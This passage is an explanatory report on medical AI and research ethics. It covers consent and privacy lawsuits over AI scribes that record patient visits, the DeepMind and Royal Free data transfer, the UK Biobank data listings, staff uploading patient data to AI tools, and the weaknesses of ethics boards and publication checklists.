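| The hospital and company run a study for publication | Yes, unless a board waives it | Often, though the study may be exempt |

De-identifying the data gives the company the most freedom, because HIPAA then no longer applies and nobody has to tell Ruth. Gerke and Simon note that the company could destroy the audio and keep a de-identified transcript instead of altering her voice, but doctors would then be unable to check a disputed note against the recording.

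If the company gives the hospital a discount in exchange for keeping identifiable recordings, the arrangement may count as a sale, which would require patients' authorization. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the patient information if feasible, but HIPAA doesn't specify whether that includes a model trained on it. The law firm Alston & Bird advises hospitals to check the terms on retention, secondary use and AI training in their contracts, which patients normally can't see.

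Whether the work is labelled research matters less under the GDPR, because a scribe company that trains its own model on patients' voices becomes a controller for that use and takes on all the duties described earlier.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The best-known dispute over this boundary began in 2015, when the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, agreed to work with Google's AI company DeepMind on an app called Streams. The app alerted doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury. The records included test results and several years of hospital history.

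The two organisations treated the work as direct care, so no ethics board approved the transfer. The National Data Guardian rejected the claim of implied consent because the records first went to DeepMind for testing, even though Streams might help to treat patients once doctors were using it.

The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled against the Royal Free trust in July 2017. She found that patients had not been told enough and would not have expected this use, and that the trust had not justified sending so many records for a test. The trust had to sign an undertaking, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, but it paid no fine. She ruled against the trust and not DeepMind because the trust was the data controller and DeepMind its contractor.

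Streams applied a fixed NHS formula and did not use machine learning. The case is still a useful precedent for AI because any hospital whose vendor wants data for a clinical tool could also argue that software under development already counts as care.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Under English procedure, Prismall could represent everyone only if they all had the same interest, so the judges considered the least harm that any member of the group could have suffered. Some patients' records contained little of consequence, or facts they had already made public, and a claim based on that minimum had no realistic prospect of success. The patients received no compensation, and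 no court decided whether the transfer was lawful.

### The case against Dayton Children's

American patients are now bringing similar complaints about AI scribes. In a suit filed in federal court in Ohio in late November 2026, a mother using the name Jane Doe alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital recorded her children's visits with the widely used scribe Abridge without meaningful informed consent. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes her complaint: "No one told them, before or during the visit". *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the visits included mental health care.

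She also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that in some cases the hospital didn't tell parents about model training. She wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations, that it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology, and that it can't discuss the details of pending litigation.

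The case has just begun, and no court has tested any of this. Van Alstin writes that it already has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that it was filed as a class action. A judge normally decides much later, after hearing both sides, whether one person may represent a class, so it is safer to call it a proposed class action.

The complaint also says the hospital adopted Abridge in all its clinics in May 2025. Local news reports from around that time said about a quarter of the hospital's providers used it. Both could be right if every clinic had the software but most providers had not yet used it. Dayton Children's had announced the partnership in a press release, but that is poor evidence that a parent in the emergency department knew about it.

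### Other suits over recorded visits

Jose Saucedo filed the first of these suits against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in a California state court in late November 2025. He says he learned of the recording by reading the notes from his July appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Sharp said that privacy was a top priority and that it could not comment on pending litigation, in a report carried by ArcaMax. The case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered it in spring 2026.

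If a template adds "the patient consented" to every note, that statement is not evidence that a patient agreed. Hospitals could solve this cheaply by keeping the part of the audio in which the patient agrees. EMARKETER points out that Abridge publishes scripts for clinicians to read aloud when they ask for consent, so wording was available, and the dispute is about whether anyone used it.

The fullest court document is *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed on 8 April. It concerns two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, and alleges that they recorded three patients through Abridge without the patients' knowledge. It also alleges that neither system required staff to follow a script or gave patients a reliable sign that the software was recording, and that no written authorization named the company receiving the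 audio, gave the purpose or explained how to revoke permission.

The complaint is much weaker on training. It lists "model improvement", troubleshooting and quality assurance as purposes for which people at the company could use the recordings, but only "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet show. Only the contract and the company's internal records would settle the point, and the plaintiffs won't see those unless the case gets far enough for the court to order disclosure.

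Holland & Knight (2026) lists another California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with claims of secret recording and false notes similar to Saucedo's. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in November on a Pittsburgh suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, involving Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and Highmark Health. Five suits in a year show that lawyers consider such cases promising, but not how often hospitals record without asking.

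Patients may also struggle to find out what the software recorded. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a 2026 ruling in Washington State, where a judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like a doctor's handwritten notes. Under that reasoning, a patient could read the note the software wrote but not hear the recording it came from.

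### Laws on recording conversations

About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. California lets patients claim $5,000 for each violation without proving financial loss, and the Sutter plaintiffs treat each recorded visit as a separate violation. On that reading, a hospital that recorded 10,000 visits without consent could owe $50 million. California's medical privacy law adds $1,000 for each patient whose records are negligently released. That law also has an exception for companies that process medical data for a provider, which the health systems will probably cite.

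Ohio and federal wiretap laws are less strict and generally require only one person's consent, which the doctor can give. This exemption doesn't apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The Dayton and Sutter plaintiffs will have to overcome the one-person consent rule on any claim under those laws. In earlier suits over tracking software on hospital websites, judges disagreed on whether a privacy violation was enough to make the exemption unavailable.

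Consent to a recording for one purpose may not cover its use for another. Gerke and Simon cite *US v. Hollern*, in which patients signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors on selling long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the federal Wiretap Act. A hospital that asks a patient to let software "help with your notes" and then lets the company train on her voice is less dishonest, but it also allows a use she wasn't asked about.

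Training can also change how a court sees the vendor. Some Californian judges treat a software company as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, while others ask whether the company can use the conversation for its own purposes. In 2025 a federal judge took the second approach and let a suit over Google's call-centre software proceed, because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to train its models. Under that test, a contract that forbids training protects the hospital as well as the patient.

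A case about office meetings gives some idea of how such claims fare. Plaintiffs claim that Otter.ai, which makes a notetaker for video calls, trained the tool on users' conversations (Ruehr, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*). In August, a federal judge let the claims about real-time interception, eavesdropping and biometric voice data go ahead, but dismissed others, partly because several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Patients should find it easier to show that expectation in a doctor's office than colleagues do in a meeting.

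### Biometric and state health-data laws

Illinois has the strictest biometric law in the country. Since 2008, companies have needed a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. But the law excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting", and anything collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. In 2023 the state's supreme court applied the second exclusion to fingerprints that hospital workers used to open medicine cabinets.

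Ruth therefore probably has no claim under this law against a company that computes a voiceprint from her consultation. Her daughter, who sat beside her, is not a patient. If the company used the daughter's voice to train a general product, it would have to argue that the training was part of the hospital's operations. That argument is weak here, as it is under HIPAA.

Washington's My Health My Data Act requires businesses to get consent before collecting more health data than a customer's request requires, and a separate signed authorization before selling it. People can demand that a business delete their data, and they can sue over violations. Because the act excludes information that HIPAA already protects, it doesn't cover most hospital scribes, but it could cover a phone app that records a user's cough or tremor and has no connection to a hospital. A few states also regulate particular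 uses. Since 2025, Illinois has required therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.

### Orders to delete a model

Damages don't take a model out of use, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes required companies to delete theirs. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app accused of misleading users about face recognition, and the company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with their photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children, and to pay $1.5 million.

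This is a stronger remedy than anything the Common Rule or HIPAA expressly provides. The FTC could plausibly use it against a scribe company that promised hospitals not to train on patients' voices and then did. But the FTC generally has no power over non-profits, so it couldn't act against most of the hospitals. Patients can complain to the agency but can't make it act. The practical limits on deletion when a patient withdraws, described earlier, also apply to deletion orders.

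### Should ethics boards review this work?

The best argument against requiring ethics review of every change a hospital makes is that it would delay many changes that plainly help patients. In 2006 researchers reported that a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, had cut catheter infections by up to two-thirds in Michigan's intensive care units. The following year the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) objected that the project was research and had not gone through proper ethics review. Data collection stopped, and resumed only after OHRP decided in early 2008 that the hospitals could continue without that review.

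Review boards might also add little protection, given the exemptions, waivers and limit on weighing long-range effects described earlier. The threat of having to pay $5,000 a visit probably makes a hospital more careful than an expedited review would.

However, patients can sue only after they have been recorded, and only if they find out. Saucedo apparently found out from a mention in his notes. Protection also varies by state, so a patient in Ohio may have a weaker claim than one in California over the same software. The current boundary between research and product development also encourages secrecy, because a team that plans to publish its findings is more likely to face ethics review than one that keeps its model private.

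A hospital can act without waiting for Congress. It could leave ordinary notes and quality checks alone but have its board or data access committee decide whether an outside company may train its own models on patients' recordings. The committee could require separate consent from each patient, a ban on training with recordings from patients who have not agreed, and a record of what the company used. Recordings with identifiers removed should go through the same review, since the company would otherwise decide whether a voice or a transcript was safe. If the company won't accept those terms, the hospital can buy a scribe from another vendor.

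## How well do review and consent protect participants in practice?

Ruth and the other volunteers in the Parkinson's study have protections that patients recorded by a commercial scribe usually lack. A board has reviewed the study, they have signed a form, and a contract binds anyone who receives their films. But these protections depend on researchers following the approved plan, using properly obtained recordings and telling reviewers the truth, and on someone noticing when they don't.

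### What papers disclose about ethics

Outsiders can rarely read an ethics board's file, so they have to judge a study mostly by its paper. Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, examined 129 studies that used machine learning to predict mental illness from social media data. Later papers disclosed more than earlier ones, but at that rate it would take another eight years for the average paper to cover 75 per cent of the ethics topics the reviewers looked for. Researchers were also more likely to report how they had handled the data than how they had considered the people behind the posts.

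The review measured what papers reported, which is only a rough guide to what researchers did. A team may have had approval and left it out of the paper, and some of these studies probably needed no review because they used public posts. Naming a board doesn't prove much either, since readers can't see what the researchers told it. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the board at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, said at a December 2023 conference that boards often don't get complete disclosures about AI studies, partly because of proprietary concerns, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024).

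### What "N/A" means on the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. They answer each question with yes, no or N/A and add a short justification. Question 15 covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers told participants about those risks, and whether an ethics board approved the work. Under the guidelines, N/A means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

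Trinh and colleagues combined 2,375 scans from five public collections and answered N/A to the conference's question about ethics approval, explaining that they had collected no new patient data and that the collections had their own approvals. This is reasonable because the Common Rule often doesn't treat such work as research on human subjects. But that answer means nobody at the conference has to look up the five approvals or ask whether they cover testing commercial AI models on the scans.

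A team that works directly with hospitals has to disclose more. Mishra, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Learning of Echocardiographic Video Representations via Online Cluster Distillation*, trained a model on heart ultrasound videos, including 13,783 private videos of fetuses from British hospitals. They answered yes to question 15 and reported that they had ethics clearance and approval to anonymise the data. They withheld the approval number because NeurIPS reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so the reviewers had to take the approval on trust. In their justification, they did not mention risks or what the mothers were told, although the question covers both. For the public datasets they used, they listed licences and use agreements but no ethics approvals.

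Neither paper gives reason to suspect misconduct. The weakness is in the form, which requires the least from the teams furthest from the patients. If the Parkinson's hospital published its films, its researchers would have to answer the question about approval in their own paper, but a hundred later teams could use the films and answer N/A. If the hospital had made a mistake in obtaining consent, those teams could keep using the films without anyone having to check.

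### The autism face photographs

Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, hosted a set of more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half of them labelled "autistic". The creator had collected them from websites, with no sign that the families had agreed to research or that a clinician had confirmed the labels. Teams in many countries still used the pictures to train software that was supposed to detect autism from a child's face.

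In December 2025 The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that the publisher Springer Nature was retracting or removing nearly 40 publications based on a dataset of photographs, over concerns about consent and the reliability of the data. Such papers had been appearing for several years, and each had passed through editors and peer reviewers, any of whom could have asked where the photographs came from.

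The ethical and scientific problems both arose because nobody could trace the children to ask their parents for permission or check their diagnoses. If the two groups of pictures came from different kinds of website, a model could also score well by learning differences in lighting or image quality unrelated to autism.

Retracting a paper warns other scientists not to rely on it, but does little for the children, whose photographs remain on the computers of everyone who downloaded them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three well-known datasets of faces and people, and found that withdrawing a dataset often failed to end its use because copies and derived datasets stayed in circulation. Publishers can refuse new papers that use the data, but only if their editors recognise the dataset under another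 name.

### Staff who put patient data into AI tools

Other failures happen after a study has started properly. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, describes a notice that Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, published on 5 November 2026. Unnamed individuals had entered patient information into AI tools for processing with machine learning, without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The information included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates of service, providers' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or social security numbers.

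Leaving out the names did not de-identify the data, because HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers also includes medical record numbers and exact dates. Someone without access to the hospital's systems would still find it hard to identify a patient from a record number. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had obtained the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

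Weill Cornell discovered the problem on 6 September. The uploads took place between 10 and 20 June, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site that summarised a report in The HIPAA Journal. If those dates are right, the data had been in the tools for at least 11 weeks before the institution knew. Requesting deletion is still worthwhile, but its success depends on the companies that run the tools and on what they have already done with the data.

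A similar incident happened during a board-approved study at Loma Linda University Health in California. On 25 May 2026, a member of staff inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026). The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. The board could approve the plan for handling data, but it was not there to prevent the mistake.

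These two cases don't show how often this happens. In a survey cited by Yam News, 40 per cent of hospital staff said they had come across colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20 per cent admitted using one themselves. Most of that use was probably for care or paperwork and may not have involved patient data, but the figures make it unlikely that the few incidents hospitals have announced are the only ones.

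### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank holds health data on about half a million British volunteers and lets approved researchers around the world study the data. In April 2026 someone offered participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The best available account is the report of UK Biobank's own inquiry, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), although the inquiry acknowledged that it had limited opportunity for independent verification.

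Investigators found three listings and traced them to projects UK Biobank had approved at Chinese hospitals. In one case, the lead researcher said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, the lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered the data and exported them from its online research platform. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

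The exported files were tables, not scans or recordings, and contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. The case still matters for recordings because UK Biobank used most of the safeguards a careful hospital would choose for Ruth's film. Participants had consented, a committee had reviewed each application, and institutions had signed a contract. From mid-2024, nearly all researchers had to work on the platform instead of downloading participants' data.

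Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether the files contained participants' data. UK Biobank had already agreed in 2025 not to add GP records to the platform until such a check existed. It was buying an automated system when the listings appeared, so it knew about the problem but had not fixed it for the data already on the platform.

Before 2024 the arrangement relied even more on trust. Researchers had been downloading data to their own computers since 2012 and had to delete them when their projects ended. The contract let UK Biobank audit the deletions, but the inquiry still had to recommend a procedure for confirming them and checking a sample. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that an investigation in March 2026 had found the data exposed dozens of times on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A researcher can expose data this way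 by accidentally uploading a data file along with the program that analyses it.

UK Biobank's own monitoring did not find the first listing. An anonymous researcher reported it by email. The chair of the inquiry, Bernard Taylor, apologised that the organisation "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data.

UK Biobank responded quickly by comparison. It banned the institutions and investigators, wrote to every participant and closed the platform to all researchers, which also halted work by thousands who had done nothing wrong. On 22 October its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced that an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026). In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for government approval to reopen the platform in stages.

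### What ethics boards miss

No ethics board could have stopped the postgraduate from borrowing a login. But boards have weaknesses of their own, and WHO argues that the way they work does not suit AI research.

Ethics review can miss problems because a board examines a study before it begins, while AI researchers often think of new uses for a dataset, or discover bias in a model, near the end. Boards are supposed to check on studies as they proceed, but WHO finds that they often neglect this for lack of resources. In the United States, most AI studies of old recordings that reached a board would get expedited review, which usually means they get no yearly check.

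Another problem is that each institution has its own board. A study of posts from a social media platform may involve people in 40 countries and a research partner in only one, so it is unclear who should review it in the other 39. If several boards review a project, they may give conflicting instructions. Companies may avoid the question by using an internal committee or not applying to any board.

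Many boards also lack people who understand the methods. Members are often volunteers with little time, and WHO warns that review can become box-ticking. Its example is a project to train software on 25,000 images of bacteria and fungi from patients' samples. The board asked how the team would keep the unfinished tool from influencing care. It did not ask whether the tool would work for all patients, who could afford it or how the university would sell it. These are good questions, although an American board might reasonably reply that some of them concern long-range effects that its rules exclude from review.

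WHO's diagnosis is the judgement of an expert group and doesn't count how many harmful studies boards have approved. The evidence on inconsistency is firmer, because researchers can send one protocol to many boards and compare the answers. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, did this while setting up a study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

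| Decision on the same study | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

One site gave the study an exemption, but according to Green and colleagues, the study did not qualify for it. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

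McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003) found similar differences among 31 centres reviewing the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. Approval took between 9 and 252 days.

Some variation is legitimate, because a board may know something about local patients that others don't. But local knowledge can't explain why one board saw no need for review and another thought the risk was too great to approve. Both studies are old, and most American joint projects must now use a single board, which has removed some of the disagreement. That requirement doesn't address differences between separate projects, and AI has created new ones. For example, the University of Washington now reviews some research on de-identified data that another university would not.

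### Who can punish a violation

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can suspend an institution's permission to do federally funded research on people, which is the strongest sanction under the Common Rule. It did this at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. The suspension covered nearly all such research there, and the office began to lift it within days. Because this penalty stops every study in a hospital, it is hard to use over a video file sent to the wrong person.

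Inspections are also rare. The Government Accountability Office (2023), in *Institutional Review Boards*, counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. OHRP aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, so reaching every board once would take more than 500 years. The FDA, which oversees boards that review trials of medical products, averaged 133 inspections a year. Neither agency had assessed whether it was doing enough inspections. HHS also had no established way to measure whether boards protect participants, and the auditors recommended that it look into how to do so. OHRP has since lost its director, Molly Klote.

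HHS enforces HIPAA through a different office, which can impose fines. In 2016 the Feinstein Institute for Medical Research in New York agreed to pay $3.9 million after a thief took a laptop holding information about some 13,000 patients and research participants from an employee's car. Such settlements are uncommon. From 2003 through October 2024, the office received more than 370,000 complaints and settled or imposed a penalty in 152 cases. But many of the complaints fell outside the law, and the office resolved thousands of others by requiring changes.

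European regulators can fine organisations that misuse personal data. In September 2024 France's regulator fined Cegedim Santé, which supplies software to doctors, €800,000 for processing patients' health data without authorisation. The company had treated the data as anonymous, but the regulator found that they were only pseudonymised.

Outside government, the quickest penalties come from organisations that control access to data or publication. UK Biobank could ban the hospitals involved without going to court, and a publisher can retract a paper. Neither penalty can recover the data or compensate the participants.

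### What an injured participant can claim

Neither the Common Rule nor HIPAA gives participants a right to sue. An American participant therefore has to rely on other laws, such as state laws on negligence, privacy or breach of contract, and usually has to prove harm.

Patients can find it difficult to challenge the sharing of their records in court, even when the facts are fairly clear. In 2019 Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued the University of Chicago and Google over medical records that the university had shared for machine-learning research. The records had no names but kept dates of treatment, and he argued that Google knew enough about people's movements to identify the patients. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that he could not sue, because he had not shown that anyone had identified him or that the sharing had caused him any concrete harm.

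Members of the Havasupai Tribe did better in 2010, when Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return their blood samples. It helped that they knew whose samples the researchers had used, and for what. If a stranger used a leaked copy of Ruth's film, she would not know that it had been used, or for what.

European law is, in principle, more favourable to claimants. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. Claimants still have to prove a breach. The failure of Andrew Prismall's case over the DeepMind transfer also shows how hard it can be to bring a claim on behalf of a large group in England.

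For most participants, the realistic remedy is to withdraw and complain to a regulator, which may not investigate. A hospital could offer more by promising in the consent form to tell participants about any breach and to pay for specified losses. This promise would cost little if breaches are as rare as hospitals believe.

### The case that the present system is good enough

Many researchers would reply that these failures have hurt very few people. In *A message to our participants*, Collins wrote that UK Biobank had no evidence that any participant had been identified against their wishes, although it has shared data since 2012. By the time of the inquiry's report in June, few participants had asked to withdraw, even though UK Biobank had written to all of them about the listings. WHO reported no cases of patients being identified from the New Zealand X-rays. Researchers, rather than insurers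 or blackmailers, carried out the experiments showing that re-identification is possible.

Review also takes time that could go to research. Green and colleagues reported 4,680 hours spent on review in their study, and a delay of 252 days can end a project with a two-year grant. Patients who would have benefited from a better diagnostic test are also harmed when it arrives late, and nobody tells them about the delay. If the risk is tiny, adding another committee could do more harm than good.

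The argument about cost is strong, but the evidence that harm is rare is weaker than it looks, because a harmed participant may never learn the cause. An employer who rejects an applicant after recognising them from a leaked film doesn't have to explain why. Suppose 100 participants lost a job or an insurance policy this way over ten years, and each had a one in 100 chance of finding out why and making it public. The chance that no case would come to light is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If each instead had an even chance, the absence of known cases would be almost conclusive evidence that far fewer than 100 had been harmed.

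The dispute depends on how likely people are to discover a harm, and recent cases suggest the chance is low. UK Biobank needed an anonymous tip to learn that its data were for sale, Weill Cornell apparently took 11 weeks to notice its own uploads, and participants know much less than either institution.

Weak detection doesn't show that hidden harm exists. Someone with bad intentions can often learn more from a person's social media accounts, or from a stolen hospital database that includes names, than from a research file without names. UK Biobank's inquiry concluded that research on re-identification risk lacks hard evidence and proposed that several research resources jointly commission work on it. That work could test both sides' assumptions, especially if it also covered how people use stolen data.

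People also disagree about what counts as harm. Consent rules exist partly because people have a right to decide how their data is used, and the families in the autism photographs had no chance to decide. Someone who judges safeguards only by their consequences could still call this harmless, because the families may have lost no money and may never find out.

### Would the proposed repairs have worked?

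Proposals for reform usually involve reviewing studies at several stages, creating specialist committees, or having journals check more. They would have had different effects on the failures above:

| Failure | Review at several stages | Specialist committee | Journal or conference check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ethics reporting | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect if editors ask for documents |
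| Autism face photographs | None, if teams never applied to a board | Could have judged the dataset once for every later team | Could have stopped the papers but not the downloads |
| Patient data in AI tools | Small, unless someone checks daily work | Could approve tools in advance | None |
| Exports by approved users | Small, since the users hid them | Could require checks on exported files | Might catch data posted with a paper's code |
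| Boards that disagree | Could make it worse | Large effect if one committee serves many institutions | None |

**Review at several stages.** The University of Washington's three stages address WHO's complaint that boards review studies too early. A board that sees the Parkinson's study again before the hospital releases its model can ask about risks that nobody knew at the start. But each stage adds work for volunteers who may already be overloaded, and a researcher who breaks the rules is unlikely to mention it at the next review. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) argues for broader oversight that continues for as long as people use the data and is proportionate to the risk. Inoue wants tools such as audit logs to be linked to institutions' responsibility for what happens afterwards. That seems right for UK Biobank, where a log of large exports would have been useful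 only if someone had the job of reading it.

**Specialist committees.** A single committee that reviews AI studies for many hospitals would build up expertise and treat similar studies consistently. It could also assess a popular dataset once, so later teams would not have to rely on a download page. But one mistaken approval would then affect every hospital. WHO suggests that data access committees, funders and health data hubs could share the work, because widening boards' duties could overwhelm them. Inviting other experts to existing board meetings would be easier. At Cornell University, whose board is separate from Weill Cornell's, the chief information security officer attends, according to Report on Research Compliance. Someone in that job is more likely than a doctor to ask which AI tools staff will use and whether the network blocks the others.

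Checks at publication come too late to prevent the collection of recordings, but many academics need to publish, which gives editors influence over them. NeurIPS could add a question about who approved the original collection of reused data and what the participants agreed to. No author using the autism photographs could have answered it satisfactorily. Editors would have to check some of the answers, because authors could easily give false ones. These checks don't affect companies that never publish.

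Checking files before they leave the platform would have closed the gap at UK Biobank more directly than any of these. Staff will probably do this by hand at first, and an automated system is due in early 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care has also issued guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on how holders should give approved users access to such data.

Exported tables are easier to check than models trained on recordings. Software can look for a file with one row per participant, but a reviewer can't tell from a model's weights whether they retain information from Ruth's film. The hospital could test each model with the membership attacks described earlier. If a model fails, the hospital could keep it and let outside researchers send in new recordings for it to score.
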